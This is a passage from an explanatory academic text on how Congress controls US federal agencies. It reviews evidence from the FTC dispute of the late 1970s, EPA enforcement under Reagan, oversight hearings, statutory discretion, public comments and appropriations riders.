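The gridlock model predicts that Congress will struggle to take back powers it has delegated. If a president can now move an agency's policy from 6 to 8, the House and the Senate both lose, but the president will veto any bill that would reverse the change. Justice Gorsuch calls this a ratchet effect, because Congress can delegate a power by simple majority but may need two thirds of both chambers to recover it. Congress should therefore delegate less in new laws, at least to agencies under a president it distrusts. It should also set more of the powers it delegates to expire. If an agency's authority lapsed and policy fell back to 3, the president would need a new law, and the House could refuse to pass it.

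In Gailmard's model, Congress has a reason to put one committee in charge of each agency, since a president who can fire commissioners at will can act faster than a group of committees. But the model also implies that this may not happen, because each member would rather somebody else gave up jurisdiction. According to Clinton and colleagues, a joint committee considered matching committees to the structure of the executive branch in the early 1990s, but decided that the executive branch should reorganise first.

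The theory of structural choice predicts that coalitions will look for other ways to protect their agencies. They may write longer statutes, set deadlines that courts can enforce, give private groups more rights to sue, or leave more of the work to the states. *Slaughter* also leaves room for bodies that investigate and report to Congress without enforcing the law. Fixed terms and requirements that members come from both parties are now much weaker safeguards. Sotomayor observed that a president can cut short any fixed term and can defeat a party requirement by firing the members from one party. Civil service protection is also a less reliable substitute than it was, because a 2026 rule makes it easier to fire tens of thousands of career staff.

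McNollgast's theory also predicts more procedures and more lawsuits, so a general increase in either would not show which theory is right. Laws passed while one party holds both Congress and the presidency would provide a better test. The ally principle, taken alone, predicts that Congress will give agencies wide discretion under these conditions. Moe's theory predicts that Congress will still restrict them, because the next president could replace their leaders on the first day in office.

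## Statistical studies of agency decisions: the FTC dispute and the problem of proof

In the late 1970s the Federal Trade Commission was the best-known American example of an agency out of control. It wanted to restrict television advertising aimed at children, a plan the press called "kid-vid". It was suing the largest oil companies and cereal makers, and investigating insurers, used-car dealers, undertakers and opticians. In 1975 Congress had confirmed the FTC's power to write rules for whole industries, and the commission then started sixteen major rulemakings within fifteen months, according to Muris's *Rules Without Reason* (1982).

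In September 1979 senators attacked the FTC at hearings. Over the next two years Congress stopped the children's advertising rule and the most controversial investigations, and gave itself a veto over new FTC rules. Senator John Durkin called the measures "shock therapy for bureaucrats". The usual explanation was that Congress had neglected the FTC for years and was finally reining it in.

### The subcommittee behind the commission

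Barry Weingast and Mark Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), argued that the FTC had been doing what its overseers wanted until those overseers changed. Under their theory of congressional dominance, committees steer agencies through incentives even when the committees seem inattentive. They reward helpful agencies with money, influence the choice of nominees long before confirmation hearings, and keep in touch informally through their staff. They save public hearings for agencies that go against their wishes, so a well-controlled agency should face few hearings.

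Much of the FTC's activism had begun in Congress. Three Democrats on the Senate's consumer subcommittee, Warren Magnuson, Philip Hart and Frank Moss, held hearings on subjects that the FTC later took up. As late as 1977, Congress was complaining that the commission wrote rules too slowly. Michael Pertschuk, who became the FTC's chairman that year, had been chief of staff of the subcommittee's parent committee and had written much of the law he now enforced.

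After the 1976 election the subcommittee shrank from fourteen members to six, only two of whom had served on it before. Weingast and Moran measured its views with the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal campaign group, gives members of Congress for their votes. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26 and its chairman's from 50 to 32, while the Senate average fell only from 46 to 38. On Weingast and Moran's account, the new subcommittee used the 1979 hearings to reverse its predecessor's policies.

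Some details fit this account less well. The subcommittee's average rating was still 57 in 1977, after most of the old members had left, so its big fall came after the turnover. Durkin, who was pleased with the shock therapy, was one of the two senators who had stayed on.

### Ratings and case types

Weingast and Moran also used the FTC's choice of cases to try to show that the subcommittee had controlled the commission before 1977. They published the full analysis as *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (1983).

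The FTC enforces many laws and decides how to divide its cases among them. If the subcommittee controlled the agency, a more liberal membership should have raised the share of cases under new consumer laws, such as the Truth in Lending Act, which makes lenders disclose the cost of credit. It should also have lowered the share under older laws, such as the Robinson-Patman Act, which restricts the discounts suppliers can give large buyers, and the labelling laws for fur, wool and textiles.

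According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, the pair used a logit model, which relates the odds that a case is of a certain type to other variables. If ten more rating points doubled the odds of a lending case, for example, a 20% probability would rise to 33%, and another ten points would raise it to 50%.

The estimates for 1964 to 1976 matched the prediction. A higher subcommittee rating was associated with a larger share of lending cases and smaller shares of Robinson-Patman and labelling cases. The chairman's rating was similarly related to lending cases, so a subcommittee and chairman who moved in the same direction would reinforce each other. Weingast and Moran concluded that the evidence "flatly contradicts" the view that agencies are virtually independent of Congress.

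That is a strong conclusion to draw from thirteen years of ratings, however many cases the FTC brought in that time. Also, Congress did not pass the Truth in Lending Act until 1968, so there were no lending cases in the first few years. Anything higher in the 1970s than in the mid-1960s would tend to correlate with a larger share of lending cases.

### What the critics said

**The ratings are a rough measure of what senators wanted from the FTC.** Weingast and Moran reported correctly predicting 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC issues. If four fifths of senators voted the same way, always guessing the majority side would score 80%, so how impressive their result is depends on how lopsided the votes were. In a letter to *Regulation*, which had published the 1982 article, the law scholar Paul Chassy pointed out that the new subcommittee chairman, Wendell Ford, had a low rating but a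 good record on consumer protection. The averages are also volatile because they cover only six people. Replacing one senator rated 90 with another rated 10 would lower the average by about 13 points.

Muris objected in *Regulatory Policymaking at the Federal Trade Commission* (1986) that the case types were mostly minor. He had run the agency's consumer protection bureau and then its competition bureau under President Reagan. In a count of cases, one about a mislabelled fur coat counts as much as the suit against Exxon and other oil companies, the most expensive antitrust action the FTC had brought. Such a count also leaves out rules, which the quarrel of 1979 was largely about. Chassy thought that consumer protection cases had declined because the commission was switching from cases to rules, and that Congress, if anything, wanted it to switch back.

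**Weingast and Moran's analysis omits presidents and chairmen.** Chassy attributed the decline in Robinson-Patman cases to the departure of one chairman, Paul Rand Dixon. In 1969 the American Bar Association and a team working for the consumer advocate Ralph Nader published scathing reports on the FTC, and President Nixon appointed new chairmen to change it. *Achieving Change at the Federal Trade Commission*, by Muris and Howard Beales, another former FTC official, describes this as one of two occasions in a dozen years when new leaders set out to remake the agency. The change in leadership fell in the middle of the period Weingast and Moran studied, so their ratings could be picking up the effect of Nixon's appointments, although congressional encouragement also helped the new leaders.

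In his 1987 assessment of the congressional dominance theory, Terry Moe's central complaints were that nobody had shown how the control worked and that the theory neglected presidents and agency leaders. A correlation between ratings and cases does not show that a committee used money or appointments to produce it. Moe's research on the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which rules on disputes between unions and employers, gave him reason for doubt. In *Interests, Institutions, and Positive Theory* (1987), he reported that a technical formula based on expected caseload in effect set the board's budget, and that the budget had no bearing on the decisions that business and unions cared about. Senators mostly deferred to the president's choice of board members. The NLRB is only one agency, however, and the FTC may have been easier to influence.

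Robert Katzmann, a political scientist who had written a book about the FTC, added in another letter that Weingast and Moran had ignored the House of Representatives. He also thought business lobbying and public disaffection with regulation had changed over the same years as the subcommittee. In a 1981 lecture, Pertschuk likewise blamed lobbying for the revolt against his commission. If a change in the political climate moved the senators and the FTC in the same direction, the two would be correlated even if neither influenced the other.

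Influence may also run from the agency to Congress. Chassy noted that the FTC's Republican leaders had lobbied hard for the consumer laws of the 1970s. In *The Federal Trade Commission as an Independent Agency* (2015), William Kovacic, a former FTC chairman, and Marc Winerman describe political pressure on competition agencies as relentless and observe that it grows with an agency's powers. An agency that does more will therefore attract more attention from politicians, regardless of who decided that it should.

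### How Weingast and Moran replied

Weingast and Moran answered the letters in 1982 and Muris in *Congress and Regulatory Agency Choice* (1986). In 1982 they accepted that the commissioners and staff had been creative and enterprising, but said this was what the subcommittee wanted. They argued that an agency may think of all the new policies itself, but Congress influences which ones survive, and officials learn to propose those that please the right members' constituents.

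They also accepted Katzmann's argument that staff lawyers wanted trial experience and that economists cared about efficiency. They compared these preferences to the constraints on a company building a factory. The company has to consider unions and unreliable suppliers, but nobody can predict what it will build without knowing that it wants a profit. Professional habits also could not explain why the mix of cases changed from year to year.

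This is a good answer to Katzmann, because something fairly constant cannot easily explain a change, but it does not work against Chassy, because a new chairman is a change. They also argue that it cannot be a coincidence that committees full of farm-state members oversee agencies that serve farmers. It probably isn't, but a law that tells an agency to help farmers would produce the same pattern even if the committee never looked at the agency again.

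The student notes say that the statistics in the 1983 paper had serious problems, and that Weingast and Moran redid the analysis with Randall Calvert. Better statistics could deal with a missing chairman or a poor measure of senators' views, but the deeper problem is that congressional control and agency autonomy can produce the same data.

### Observational equivalence

Suppose an agency gains 10 from ignoring a committee's wishes, and the committee imposes a penalty of 40 if it notices. If the chance of being noticed is one half, the expected penalty is 20, so the agency complies. The committee then imposes no penalties, just as it would impose none if it never watched.

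In this example, penalties appear only if the chance of being noticed is above zero but below a quarter, where the threat is real but too weak to deter. A researcher who finds more punishment at one agency than at another therefore cannot tell which one the committee controls better. Weingast and Moran's most durable argument is a version of this point. They argued that scarce hearings, the main evidence for runaway agencies, fit their own theory equally well. The scarcity is itself open to dispute, since Mitchell (1984), in *Federal Trade Commission policy making and Congress, 1970-1983*, judged oversight of the FTC to be thorough.

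A correlation between an agency's decisions and its committee's views is better evidence of control than a count of hearings, because it rules out the possibility that the agency is pursuing unrelated aims. But it does not rule out the possibility that the agency agrees with the committee. Pertschuk, for example, had helped senators write the policies he pursued, so he did not need to be threatened into pursuing them.

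| | Agency fears the committee | Agency agrees with the committee | Agency has unrelated aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | None | None | None, if nobody watches |
| Decisions match the committee's views | Yes | Yes | No |
| Committee's views change, agency's do not | Decisions change | Decisions stay the same | Decisions stay the same |
| Agency's views change, committee's do not | Decisions stay the same | Decisions change | Decisions change |

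The last two rows contain the useful tests. To run them, a researcher must know what the agency wants independently of what it does. Joshua Clinton and colleagues (2012) identified the lack of comparable measures of agencies' preferences as a major obstacle to testing theories of control.

Calvert, McCubbins and Weingast (1989), in *A Theory of Political Control and Agency Discretion*, gave these ideas a formal basis. They separated an agency's authority to decide from its real influence over the result, which they call "discretion", an unusual use of the word. In the simplest version of their model, officials make every decision and politicians do nothing visible, yet policy depends entirely on what the politicians want, because they chose the officials and the officials know they could intervene. Knowing who makes the decisions therefore reveals little about control. To judge that, a researcher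 has to know whether policy would differ if the officials had wanted something else.

The FTC's behaviour after 1977 comes close to such a test, and the result fits poorly with congressional dominance. By 1979 the subcommittee had become much less liberal, while Pertschuk's views had presumably not changed. The commission continued with its rules until Congress stopped it. Weingast and Moran explained that many proceedings were already under way and that Pertschuk may have been unusually stubborn. Both explanations are plausible, but what distinguishes their theory is the claim that agencies adjust before anyone punishes them. In the one period when the overseers' views moved sharply away from the agency's, the agency adjusted only after Congress had punished it.

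The episode does show that Congress could restrain an agency it disliked. Clarkson and Muris (1980) had made this point before Weingast and Moran, arguing in *Constraining the Federal Trade Commission* that Congress controlled the FTC poorly except in the rare periods when the political environment turned hostile. The crackdown fits both accounts equally well.

### The EPA under Reagan

Later studies tracked an agency's decisions month by month around sudden changes in what politicians wanted. Reagan's election suited this method well because he wanted less environmental regulation, while most of the EPA's career staff had joined an agency whose purpose was to regulate pollution.

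Dan Wood tested how far the Environmental Protection Agency followed President Reagan in *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements* (1988). He used a method named after the statisticians George Box and George Tiao, in which the researcher first models how a series normally behaves, including seasonal swings and the tendency of one month to resemble the last, and then estimates whether it shifted after a known event. Without the first step, an ordinary seasonal dip could be mistaken for obedience to a new president.

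Wood's data ran from 1977 to 1985. The student notes in Wikisum's *Wood* describe two monthly series, one of air pollution monitoring and one of actions against violators, and report how they moved:

| Time | Event | What simple obedience would predict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1981 | Reagan takes office | A fall | A sharp rise |
| Following months | Reagan's appointees take over | A fall | Activity stays high |
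| October 1981 | Budget cuts take effect | A fall | A fall |
| March 1983 | The EPA's head resigns under pressure from Congress | A rise | A return to the 1980 level, then a further rise |

The rise in early 1981 is the most telling result. The agency would have cut back if it had feared the president, and carried on as before if nobody had been influencing it. The most likely explanation is that officials were paying attention to politics, expected restrictions, and resisted by doing as much as they could before the restrictions arrived. Some of the rise may instead reflect cases that officials had begun under President Carter.

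This resistance does not show up in annual data. Suppose an agency takes 100 enforcement actions a month, raises this to 110 for the first nine months under a new president, and drops to 30 from October on, when its budget falls. Its annual total goes from 1,200 to 1,080 and then to 360 in the president's second year, which looks like prompt and growing obedience. When Wood converted his own series to annual figures, the EPA appeared very responsive to Reagan. Weingast and Moran's thirteen annual ratings could not have shown such a reaction.

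The fall in October 1981 is harder to interpret. Congress had approved the cuts, so the staff may have concluded that both of their main principals wanted less enforcement. But a smaller budget also limits what an agency can do, whatever its staff want. Anne Gorsuch, who ran the EPA at the time, cut its budget by a quarter and its workforce by a fifth, according to the history website Bunk. If enforcement had fallen because inspectors had left, the decline would show that politicians can weaken an agency, not that they can make it carry out their policy.

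Several things also changed at once in March 1983. Gorsuch left, Congress was investigating the agency, and Reagan soon brought back William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's respected first head. Any of these could have raised enforcement. Wood concluded that the increase was larger than congressional pressure would explain, and that the staff's own commitment drove much of it. Bunk provides some independent evidence of what the staff wanted, reporting that they celebrated the departures of Gorsuch and other political appointees with eight cases of champagne, and that one employee took leave to sell commemorative T-shirts.

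Wood concluded more broadly that elected politicians have limited influence over an agency that has ample resources and is eager to use them. In the terms of the standard delegation models, the EPA was expert and had preferences far from the president's, so its resistance does not imply that most agencies resist.

### Which tools of control worked

In *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991), Wood and Waterman applied similar methods to seven agencies in the late Carter and early Reagan years. They matched each agency's output to the dates of particular political actions and found that all seven responded. Political appointments had the strongest effects, ahead of budget changes, new laws, signals from Congress and reorganisations.

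The order of events was different in clean-air enforcement, which stayed high for months under Reagan's appointees and fell when its funding fell. Wood's conclusion about the EPA implies that new appointees may have less effect where career staff are committed and have the means to keep working. The public organisations most likely to reveal such conditions are also hard to compare. *Testing the theoretical determinants of political control*, a follow-up study of more than 1,000 public organisations, attributes the field's slow progress after Wood and Waterman to the need to measure expertise, outside support, budget autonomy and many other factors at the same time.

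An agency's response to a new head could reflect the wishes of either the president or the Senate, so the importance of appointments does not settle the dispute over congressional dominance. It also does not show how well politicians control people who disagree with them. A president who replaces an agency's head with an ally changes what the agency's leadership wants, and may not need to supervise the new head further. Such replacements have become easier at the FTC since the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that presidents can dismiss commissioners at will.

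Monthly series can show whether an agency's behavior changed before or after a political event, and whether it changed in the direction politicians wanted. They are much less able to separate the effects of events that happen together, as appointments, budget cuts and a change in public opinion often do after an election. They can also miss anticipation. If officials start reducing enforcement when a candidate leads in the polls, it will already be low on inauguration day, and the new president will seem to have had little effect. A flat series is also ambiguous, because it could come from an agency that ignores everyone or from one that always obeys a principal whose wishes never change.

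Close elections let researchers avoid part of this problem. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* studied how the EPA enforced the Clean Air Act against companies with and without political connections. Whether a candidate a company supported narrowly wins or narrowly loses is largely luck, so companies that supported narrow winners should otherwise be similar to those that supported narrow losers, and the views of EPA staff should not depend on which group a company is in.

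The study found no difference in emissions or in the number of EPA investigations, but connected companies faced less enforcement and lower penalties. The gap was larger where the politician could influence regulators. Shared preferences do not easily explain this pattern, and the method would detect influence even if no politician ever called the agency and officials merely feared that one might. But favours for particular companies are not the same as control of policy, and they may take the agency further from what Congress as a whole intended. A count of investigations alone would also have missed these favours.

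## Legislative records: hearings, statutes and public comments

The FTC dispute was partly about why Congress held so few oversight hearings, but scholars who counted hearings across all agencies found a good many. Joel Aberbach, in *Keeping a Watchful Eye* (1990), found that the days committees spent on oversight roughly quadrupled between 1961 and 1983. Committees had more staff, and divided government, in which the president's party doesn't control Congress, had made it harder to pass laws instead. He also concluded that committee staff watched agencies fairly regularly, which is more patrolling than the fire-alarm theory implies. Steven Balla and Christopher Deering (2013) classified hearings as patrols or alarms and found more patrols.

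Many hearings are hard to classify as patrols or alarms. Feinstein looked at 5,202 oversight hearings that House committees held between 1991 and 2012. The topics of 92% of them had appeared in the previous year in an inspector general's report, a GAO list of management problems, or an editorial in the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*. Inspectors general routinely audit agencies from within, which is a kind of patrol, but a committee that holds a hearing because of an audit is responding to an alarm.

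### When committees hold hearings

If principals watch agents more closely when their preferences differ, hearings should increase under divided government. MacDonald and McGrath (2016), in *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, found that they did between 1947 and 2010. But hearings also increased when a chamber that had opposed the previous president had a majority from the new president's party. Each chamber then held about 85 more days of hearings a year than under long-standing unified control. The overall average was 292 days a year.

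The increase was larger when the other party had held the presidency longer. The model predicts about 450 days of House hearings a year after four years of opposition presidents, and more than 625 after twelve. MacDonald and McGrath argue that committees use these hearings to get friendly appointees to undo the previous administration's policies. Under President Reagan, for instance, the agency responsible for job discrimination laws sharply cut enforcement without any change in the law. A Democratic Congress that wanted more enforcement in 1993 therefore needed a willing agency head more than a new statute.

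As this account predicts, committees in these periods held 9% more hearings on agencies whose outlook matched the new president's than on other agencies. The data cover only 1999 to 2011, when the presidency changed hands twice, and MacDonald and McGrath accept that they have no direct evidence of agencies changing policy. Even so, the result suggests that a rise in hearings is not necessarily a sign of disobedient agencies, because committees may be working with agencies that agree with them.

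Hearings are also only part of what committees do. Selin found that from 1999 to 2021, the House and Senate committees with the broadest oversight duties held 3,061 hearings, produced 744 oversight reports and received 6,248 documents from GAO. Only 42% of the reports were connected to a hearing. One single-page report criticised the Department of Energy for planning to buy $13,000 treadmills so that couriers of nuclear materials could train to run a mile.

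Selin found little relationship between divided government and any of these three activities. Selin's study covers only two committees over eleven Congresses and includes hearings about private companies, so it doesn't overturn the longer study by MacDonald and McGrath. The GAO figures also show only what GAO sent, and a committee may have ignored much of it.

### Do hearings change what agencies do?

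After regulators linked faulty Firestone tyres to more than 100 deaths, Congress passed a law in 2000 that gave the federal road safety agency several new duties. In January 2002 an inspector general reported four problems with the agency's work. At a House hearing the next month, legislators criticised the agency for two of them, and Feinstein traced what happened to all four:

| Problem | Did legislators criticise it? | What happened |
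|---|---|---|
| No system for collecting data on defects | Yes | The agency finished the first phase later that year |
| No rule requiring tyre-pressure warnings | Yes | The rule was still unfinished in September 2004 |
| Analysts did not review one another's decisions | No | The agency fixed the problem |
| Costs were over budget | No | The problem persisted |

These cases are too few to show whether hearings work, and the problems were not equally hard to fix. Having a handful of analysts check one another's work is much easier than writing a technical rule for the car industry. Feinstein therefore assembled 14,431 such "infractions" from 1991 to 2012, and matched each one that led to a hearing with one that did not. The infractions in each pair concerned the same subject and happened during the same two-year Congress. They were also similar in press coverage and in how far apart the agency,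 the committee and the House majority were politically.

Infractions recurred in the following year 33.3% of the time after a hearing and 40.9% of the time without one, or roughly one fewer repeat for every 13 infractions that led to a hearing. The effect is modest, but it counts against the view that hearings are purely symbolic.

The study provides stronger evidence about slack than about policy drift. Inspectors general reported 83% of the infractions, and their reports dealt largely with matters such as procurement and financial management. For the 2,070 infractions with the clearest political content, such as disputed rules or favouritism towards regulated firms, the estimated effect was slightly smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

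Feinstein's measure of recurrence is also rough. It sorts problems into 42 subjects and counts any later criticism of the same agency on the same subject as a recurrence. An unrelated purchasing failure can therefore count as a repeat, while a problem that auditors stop mentioning counts as solved. The matching also doesn't account for whether an important donor or interest group cared about the problem. If committees choose problems that agencies are already under pressure to fix, the study overstates the effect of hearings. But if fear of a hearing leads agencies to fix some of the problems that never receive one, the study understates the effect of oversight as a whole, because it treats those problems as unaffected by oversight.

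### Who responds to an alarm?

In late 1996 the EPA proposed stricter limits on soot and smog, and industry groups raised the alarm in Congress. In *What Happens After the Alarm?*, Hall and Miler studied how the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee responded. They counted the arguments each member made for or against the limits in letters and at five hearings. They also asked 15 lobbyists how often they had contacted each member's office.

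Both sides mostly lobbied members who already agreed with them. Industry lobbyists contacted their firm allies more than three times as often as they contacted uncommitted members. Members who heard more from friendly lobbyists then made more arguments for their side. A typical environmentalist on one of the relevant subcommittees would make about one argument for the limits with no contact from health and environmental groups, and almost four after 30 contacts. Industry allies with 80 contacts made about ten more arguments than those with none. Industry's campaign contributions had no detectable effect, although more than half the committee had received at least $30,000.

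Lobbying does not seem to have created these alliances, because environmental groups had privately rated the members' views more than a month before the lobbying began. Lobbyists might still have concentrated on allies they expected to be active anyway. Hall and Miler found no sign of this when they tested for it, but they could easily have missed it with a sample of 51 people.

McCubbins and Schwartz expected the people who complain to do much of the work of monitoring agencies, but in this case they also did much of the work of Congress's response. Lobbyists explained the research and drafted questions for hearings, and one described "panic calls" from young congressional staff who needed something for their members to ask. Whether an alarm gets a strong response may therefore depend on who can afford lobbyists, as well as on whose support legislators need.

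Industry had about twice as many contacts with committee members as the health and environmental groups, but President Clinton approved the limits in June 1997. Hall and Miler point out that an agency has more freedom to choose when members of Congress send it conflicting signals. Agencies gain the same advantage from disagreement in the gridlock model.

### How much discretion do statutes give?

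Statutes allow a more direct test of the ally principle because they show what Congress delegated. In *Delegating Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) analysed 257 important laws passed since the Second World War. They measured the discretion in each law by taking the share of its main provisions that gave decisions to the executive branch, then reducing it for constraints such as deadlines, reporting duties and rights of appeal. For example, if half of a law's main provisions delegate decisions and the law contains half of the possible types of constraint, its score is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

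Congress gave agencies less discretion under divided government, as the ally principle predicts. When it did delegate, it was also more likely to choose agencies further from the president's control. This evidence is indirect, however, because party control is only a proxy for the distance between an agency's preferences and those of Congress. Laws passed under divided government may also differ in subject or urgency from those passed under unified government.

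The subject of a law mattered too. Bills from the House Armed Services Committee delegated the most, while those from Ways and Means, which writes tax law, were among those that delegated least. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, for instance, itself cut the number of tax brackets from 14 to two. The ally principle cannot easily explain these differences, because the same Congress and president often dealt with both subjects. Legislators may have delegated more on military matters partly because they were less certain about them. But tax law is also technical, so they probably also wanted to decide for themselves who pays.

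The score also gives every provision equal weight. The clause requiring EPA to set air standards that protect public health counts as one delegation, as would a clause letting an agency design an application form.

Epstein and O'Halloran's account of military base closures shows how hard it can be to infer motives from a statute. In 1976 Congress required a full environmental study before any closure, which stopped closures for twelve years. By 1988 many legislators wanted the savings, but they did not trust themselves to choose the bases. Members whose districts were at risk would fight to protect their bases, and party and committee leaders might shift the cuts to other members' districts.

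The Democrats who controlled Congress also feared that a Republican Defense Department would target their districts. They had some reason to worry, since two years later Defense Secretary Dick Cheney proposed closures that put more than 99% of the lost jobs in Democratic House districts. Congress therefore gave the decision to a twelve-member commission and required that at least half of its staff come from outside the department. The commission's recommendations would take effect unless Congress rejected the whole list. The commission recommended closing 86 bases, and the House voted overwhelmingly against blocking the list.

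The ally principle explains why Congress kept the decision away from the Defense Department, but not why Congress gave up so much power under divided government. Someone who only counted delegated decisions would take the law as evidence against the principle, even though distrust of the president's appointees helped shape the law.

In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan used a simpler measure, the length of a law. They argued that the longer of two laws on the same subject usually contains more instructions and so leaves agencies less discretion. They compared laws on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, across American states, and labour laws across parliamentary democracies.

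Huber and Shipan found that divided government led to longer Medicaid laws mainly in states where legislators had the capacity to write them, using legislators' pay to measure capacity. A part-time legislature may distrust an agency but lack the time and expertise to give it detailed orders. The finding supports a conditional version of the ally principle, in which distrust reduces discretion only if the legislature is able to write detailed laws. A short statute may therefore reflect either trust or a lack of capacity.

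A statute's length is an imperfect measure of how much it constrains an agency, because extra pages can grant powers as well as restrict them. Even the very long Affordable Care Act left decisions about contraception coverage to an agency.

### Whose comments change rules?

Comments on proposed rules show what outsiders asked an agency to do, and comparing the proposal with the final rule shows what changed. Steven Balla used this approach in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998) to test the deck-stacking hypothesis. Congress had changed how Medicare, the health programme for older people, paid doctors in order to raise fees for primary care relative to surgery and other specialist work.

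The agency was more responsive to doctors who expected their fees to fall, which counts against the idea that notice and comment automatically protects a law's intended beneficiaries. But Balla cautioned that Congress could still have had considerable influence over the agency. For example, some legislators may have wanted to soften the cuts, and the comments alone would not show whether the agency was following their wishes when it responded to these doctors.

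In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied a wider set of rules and found that agencies changed final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not appear to do the same for other groups. This may be because businesses provided better information about costs and practical problems. Even so, the finding is hard to explain by deck-stacking, since Congress does not pass every regulatory law to help business.

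It can also be hard to tell whose view a comment represents. *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), by Marianne Bertrand and colleagues, compared companies' comments with those of non-profits that had recently received money from the companies' charitable foundations. The non-profits' comments were unusually similar to their donors'. When recent grantees commented on the same rule as their donor, the agency's discussion of the final rule was also closer to the donor's comments. The grants did not necessarily cause the similarity between the comments, because companies may support groups that already agree with them. But an agency or legislator who treats the two comments as independent could be misled.

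A final rule that matches the proposal is also ambiguous, because the agency may have ignored all the comments or may have met the main objections before publishing the proposal. An agency can also include a demand it expects to drop, and then appear responsive by dropping it.

### Control that leaves no record

A former committee staff director told MacDonald and McGrath about a nurse who had called to report that a drug built up to toxic levels in patients with poor kidneys. The label did not mention the danger, and some patients had died. The director raised this with the Food and Drug Administration, which resisted at first and then changed the label. The director thought the committee's other investigations had helped, because the agency was afraid of them. A count of hearings on drug labels would not include the nurse's call or reflect the agency's fear of investigations.

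In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which had let Congress or its committees block agency actions without passing a law. But Feinstein cites a Congressional Research Service report that identified hundreds of these vetoes still in effect in 2005. Committee vetoes survive as tacit understandings with agencies. If an agency drops a plan because it knows a committee would object, there may be no veto to record.

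The written record is incomplete as well. Selin found that Congress has no formal rules for archiving informal oversight reports, and that committees occasionally withdraw documents for political reasons. A researcher who relies on committee websites could therefore mistake missing files for a lack of oversight.

These records also don't usually show whether people benefited. Feinstein can tell whether criticism of the road safety agency stopped, but not whether fewer people died in crashes. Another staff member told MacDonald and McGrath that hearings had led phone companies to stop adding unauthorised charges to customers' bills. Regulators also investigated, and their cases led to hundreds of millions of dollars in fines and refunds. Those benefits are real, but the committee's share of the credit is hard to judge because the claim comes from someone who worked for it.

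## Budget records: appropriations, riders and withheld funds

Every year, most agencies need a new appropriation, a law that lets them spend up to a set amount. Legislators who dislike what an agency has done can therefore respond within months, without rewriting the statute that gave the agency its powers.

Appropriations laws often set broad totals and leave the details to other documents. For 2024, Congress gave the Institute of Museum and Library Services, a small grant-making agency, a single sum of $294.8 million. According to GAO's *Institute of Museum and Library Services* (2025), a table accompanying the law divided the money among eleven purposes, including $180 million in grants to states and $5.65 million for research and data.

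Appropriations committees also put instructions to agencies in the reports they write on spending bills. These usually lack the force of law, but an agency that ignores them has to ask the same committees for money the next year. The committees can issue them without the president's signature. Alexander Bolton, in *Gridlock, Bureaucratic Control, and Nonstatutory Policymaking in Congress* (2022), found that committees relied on such instructions more when gridlock made it harder to pass laws. The gridlock model, which includes only statutes, may therefore overstate how much freedom agencies gain from political disagreement. But a count of instructions doesn't show whether agencies followed them, and some may cover things an agency already planned to do.

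### What a budget cut tells an agency

A budget cut is a crude way to stop a particular action. Suppose an agency spends 90 on safety inspections, which Congress wants, and 10 on drafting a rule that Congress opposes. If Congress cuts the budget by 10 and the agency's leaders care most about the rule, they will keep drafting it and cut spending on inspections to 80.

The cut may work anyway if officials treat it as a warning. Carpenter (1996), in *Adaptive Signal Processing, Hierarchy, and Budgetary Control in Federal Regulation*, asked whether budgets influence agencies by limiting what they can afford or by signalling what politicians want. He found that presidents and congressional committees influenced agencies through the signals. On this account, the leaders in the example might drop a rule they could still pay for because they feared what the committee would do next.

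Carpenter also found that hierarchy slows an agency's response. As a rough illustration, suppose Congress cuts an agency's budget. Each year the top layer moves halfway towards what the new budget implies, and each lower layer moves halfway towards the layer above it. After two years the top layer has made 75% of the change, but the third layer has made only 31%. If Congress reverses the cut at that point, most of its effect will never have reached the field staff.

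Carpenter's finding about signals makes it more plausible that EPA staff took the October 1981 cuts as a political signal, although the cuts may have been large enough to reduce enforcement by themselves. A change of course after a cut too small to affect an agency's work would be much better evidence of obedience. Budgets also send a political signal only if politicians set them rather than leaving them to a formula, as they did for the National Labor Relations Board.

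### Why riders are more precise

A rider is a clause in a spending law that forbids or requires a particular agency action, and it avoids the problem with the cut. In the example, Congress could forbid the agency to spend anything on the rule and leave the whole 100 for inspections. Congress would not need to know what either activity cost, so the agency's information monopoly would not protect it as it does in Niskanen's model.

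The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Influence on Rulemaking and Regulation Through Appropriations Restrictions* sorts the riders that affect regulation into four types. The examples below are invented.

| What the rider restricts | How Congress could apply it to the soot limit |
|---|---|
| Completion of a particular proposed rule | No money to make a proposed limit of 9 final |
| Regulatory work in a whole area | No money for any new limit on fine particles |
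| Implementation or enforcement of a rule | No money to identify areas that breach the limit |
| Action before some condition is met | No money for a new limit until scientists finish another review |

Riders are particularly useful when Congress and the president disagree. In the gridlock example, the House is at 2, the Senate at 4 and the president at 8. If an agency plans to move policy from 4 to 6, the president would veto a bill that only prohibited the change. But if Congress puts the prohibition in the bill that funds the agency, a veto also leaves the agency without money. With squared losses, the president's loss is 12 greater at 4 than at 6, so he will sign if a funding lapse would be worse for him than that. Congress must also be willing to risk the lapse, and a rider that only forbids spending cannot move policy down to the House's ideal point of 2.

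MacDonald (2010), in *Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions*, argued that limitation riders produce policies a majority of legislators prefer to what agencies would otherwise do. He tested the argument using the number of riders in spending bills. His later study, *Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making*, examined riders from 1989 to 2009 that forbade regulations. The results supported his view that these riders give Congress influence under divided government, when it would otherwise have little.

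These studies show when Congress uses riders, but not whether riders change what agencies do. The Congressional Research Service found riders in every year it examined, yet a ban that Congress renews annually may be stopping an agency that would otherwise act, or forbidding something no official still wants to do. The absence of a rider is also ambiguous, because the agency may have dropped its plan when a committee threatened one. Cases in which a rider lapses are the most informative. If the agency then resumes the work, the rider had probably been preventing it.

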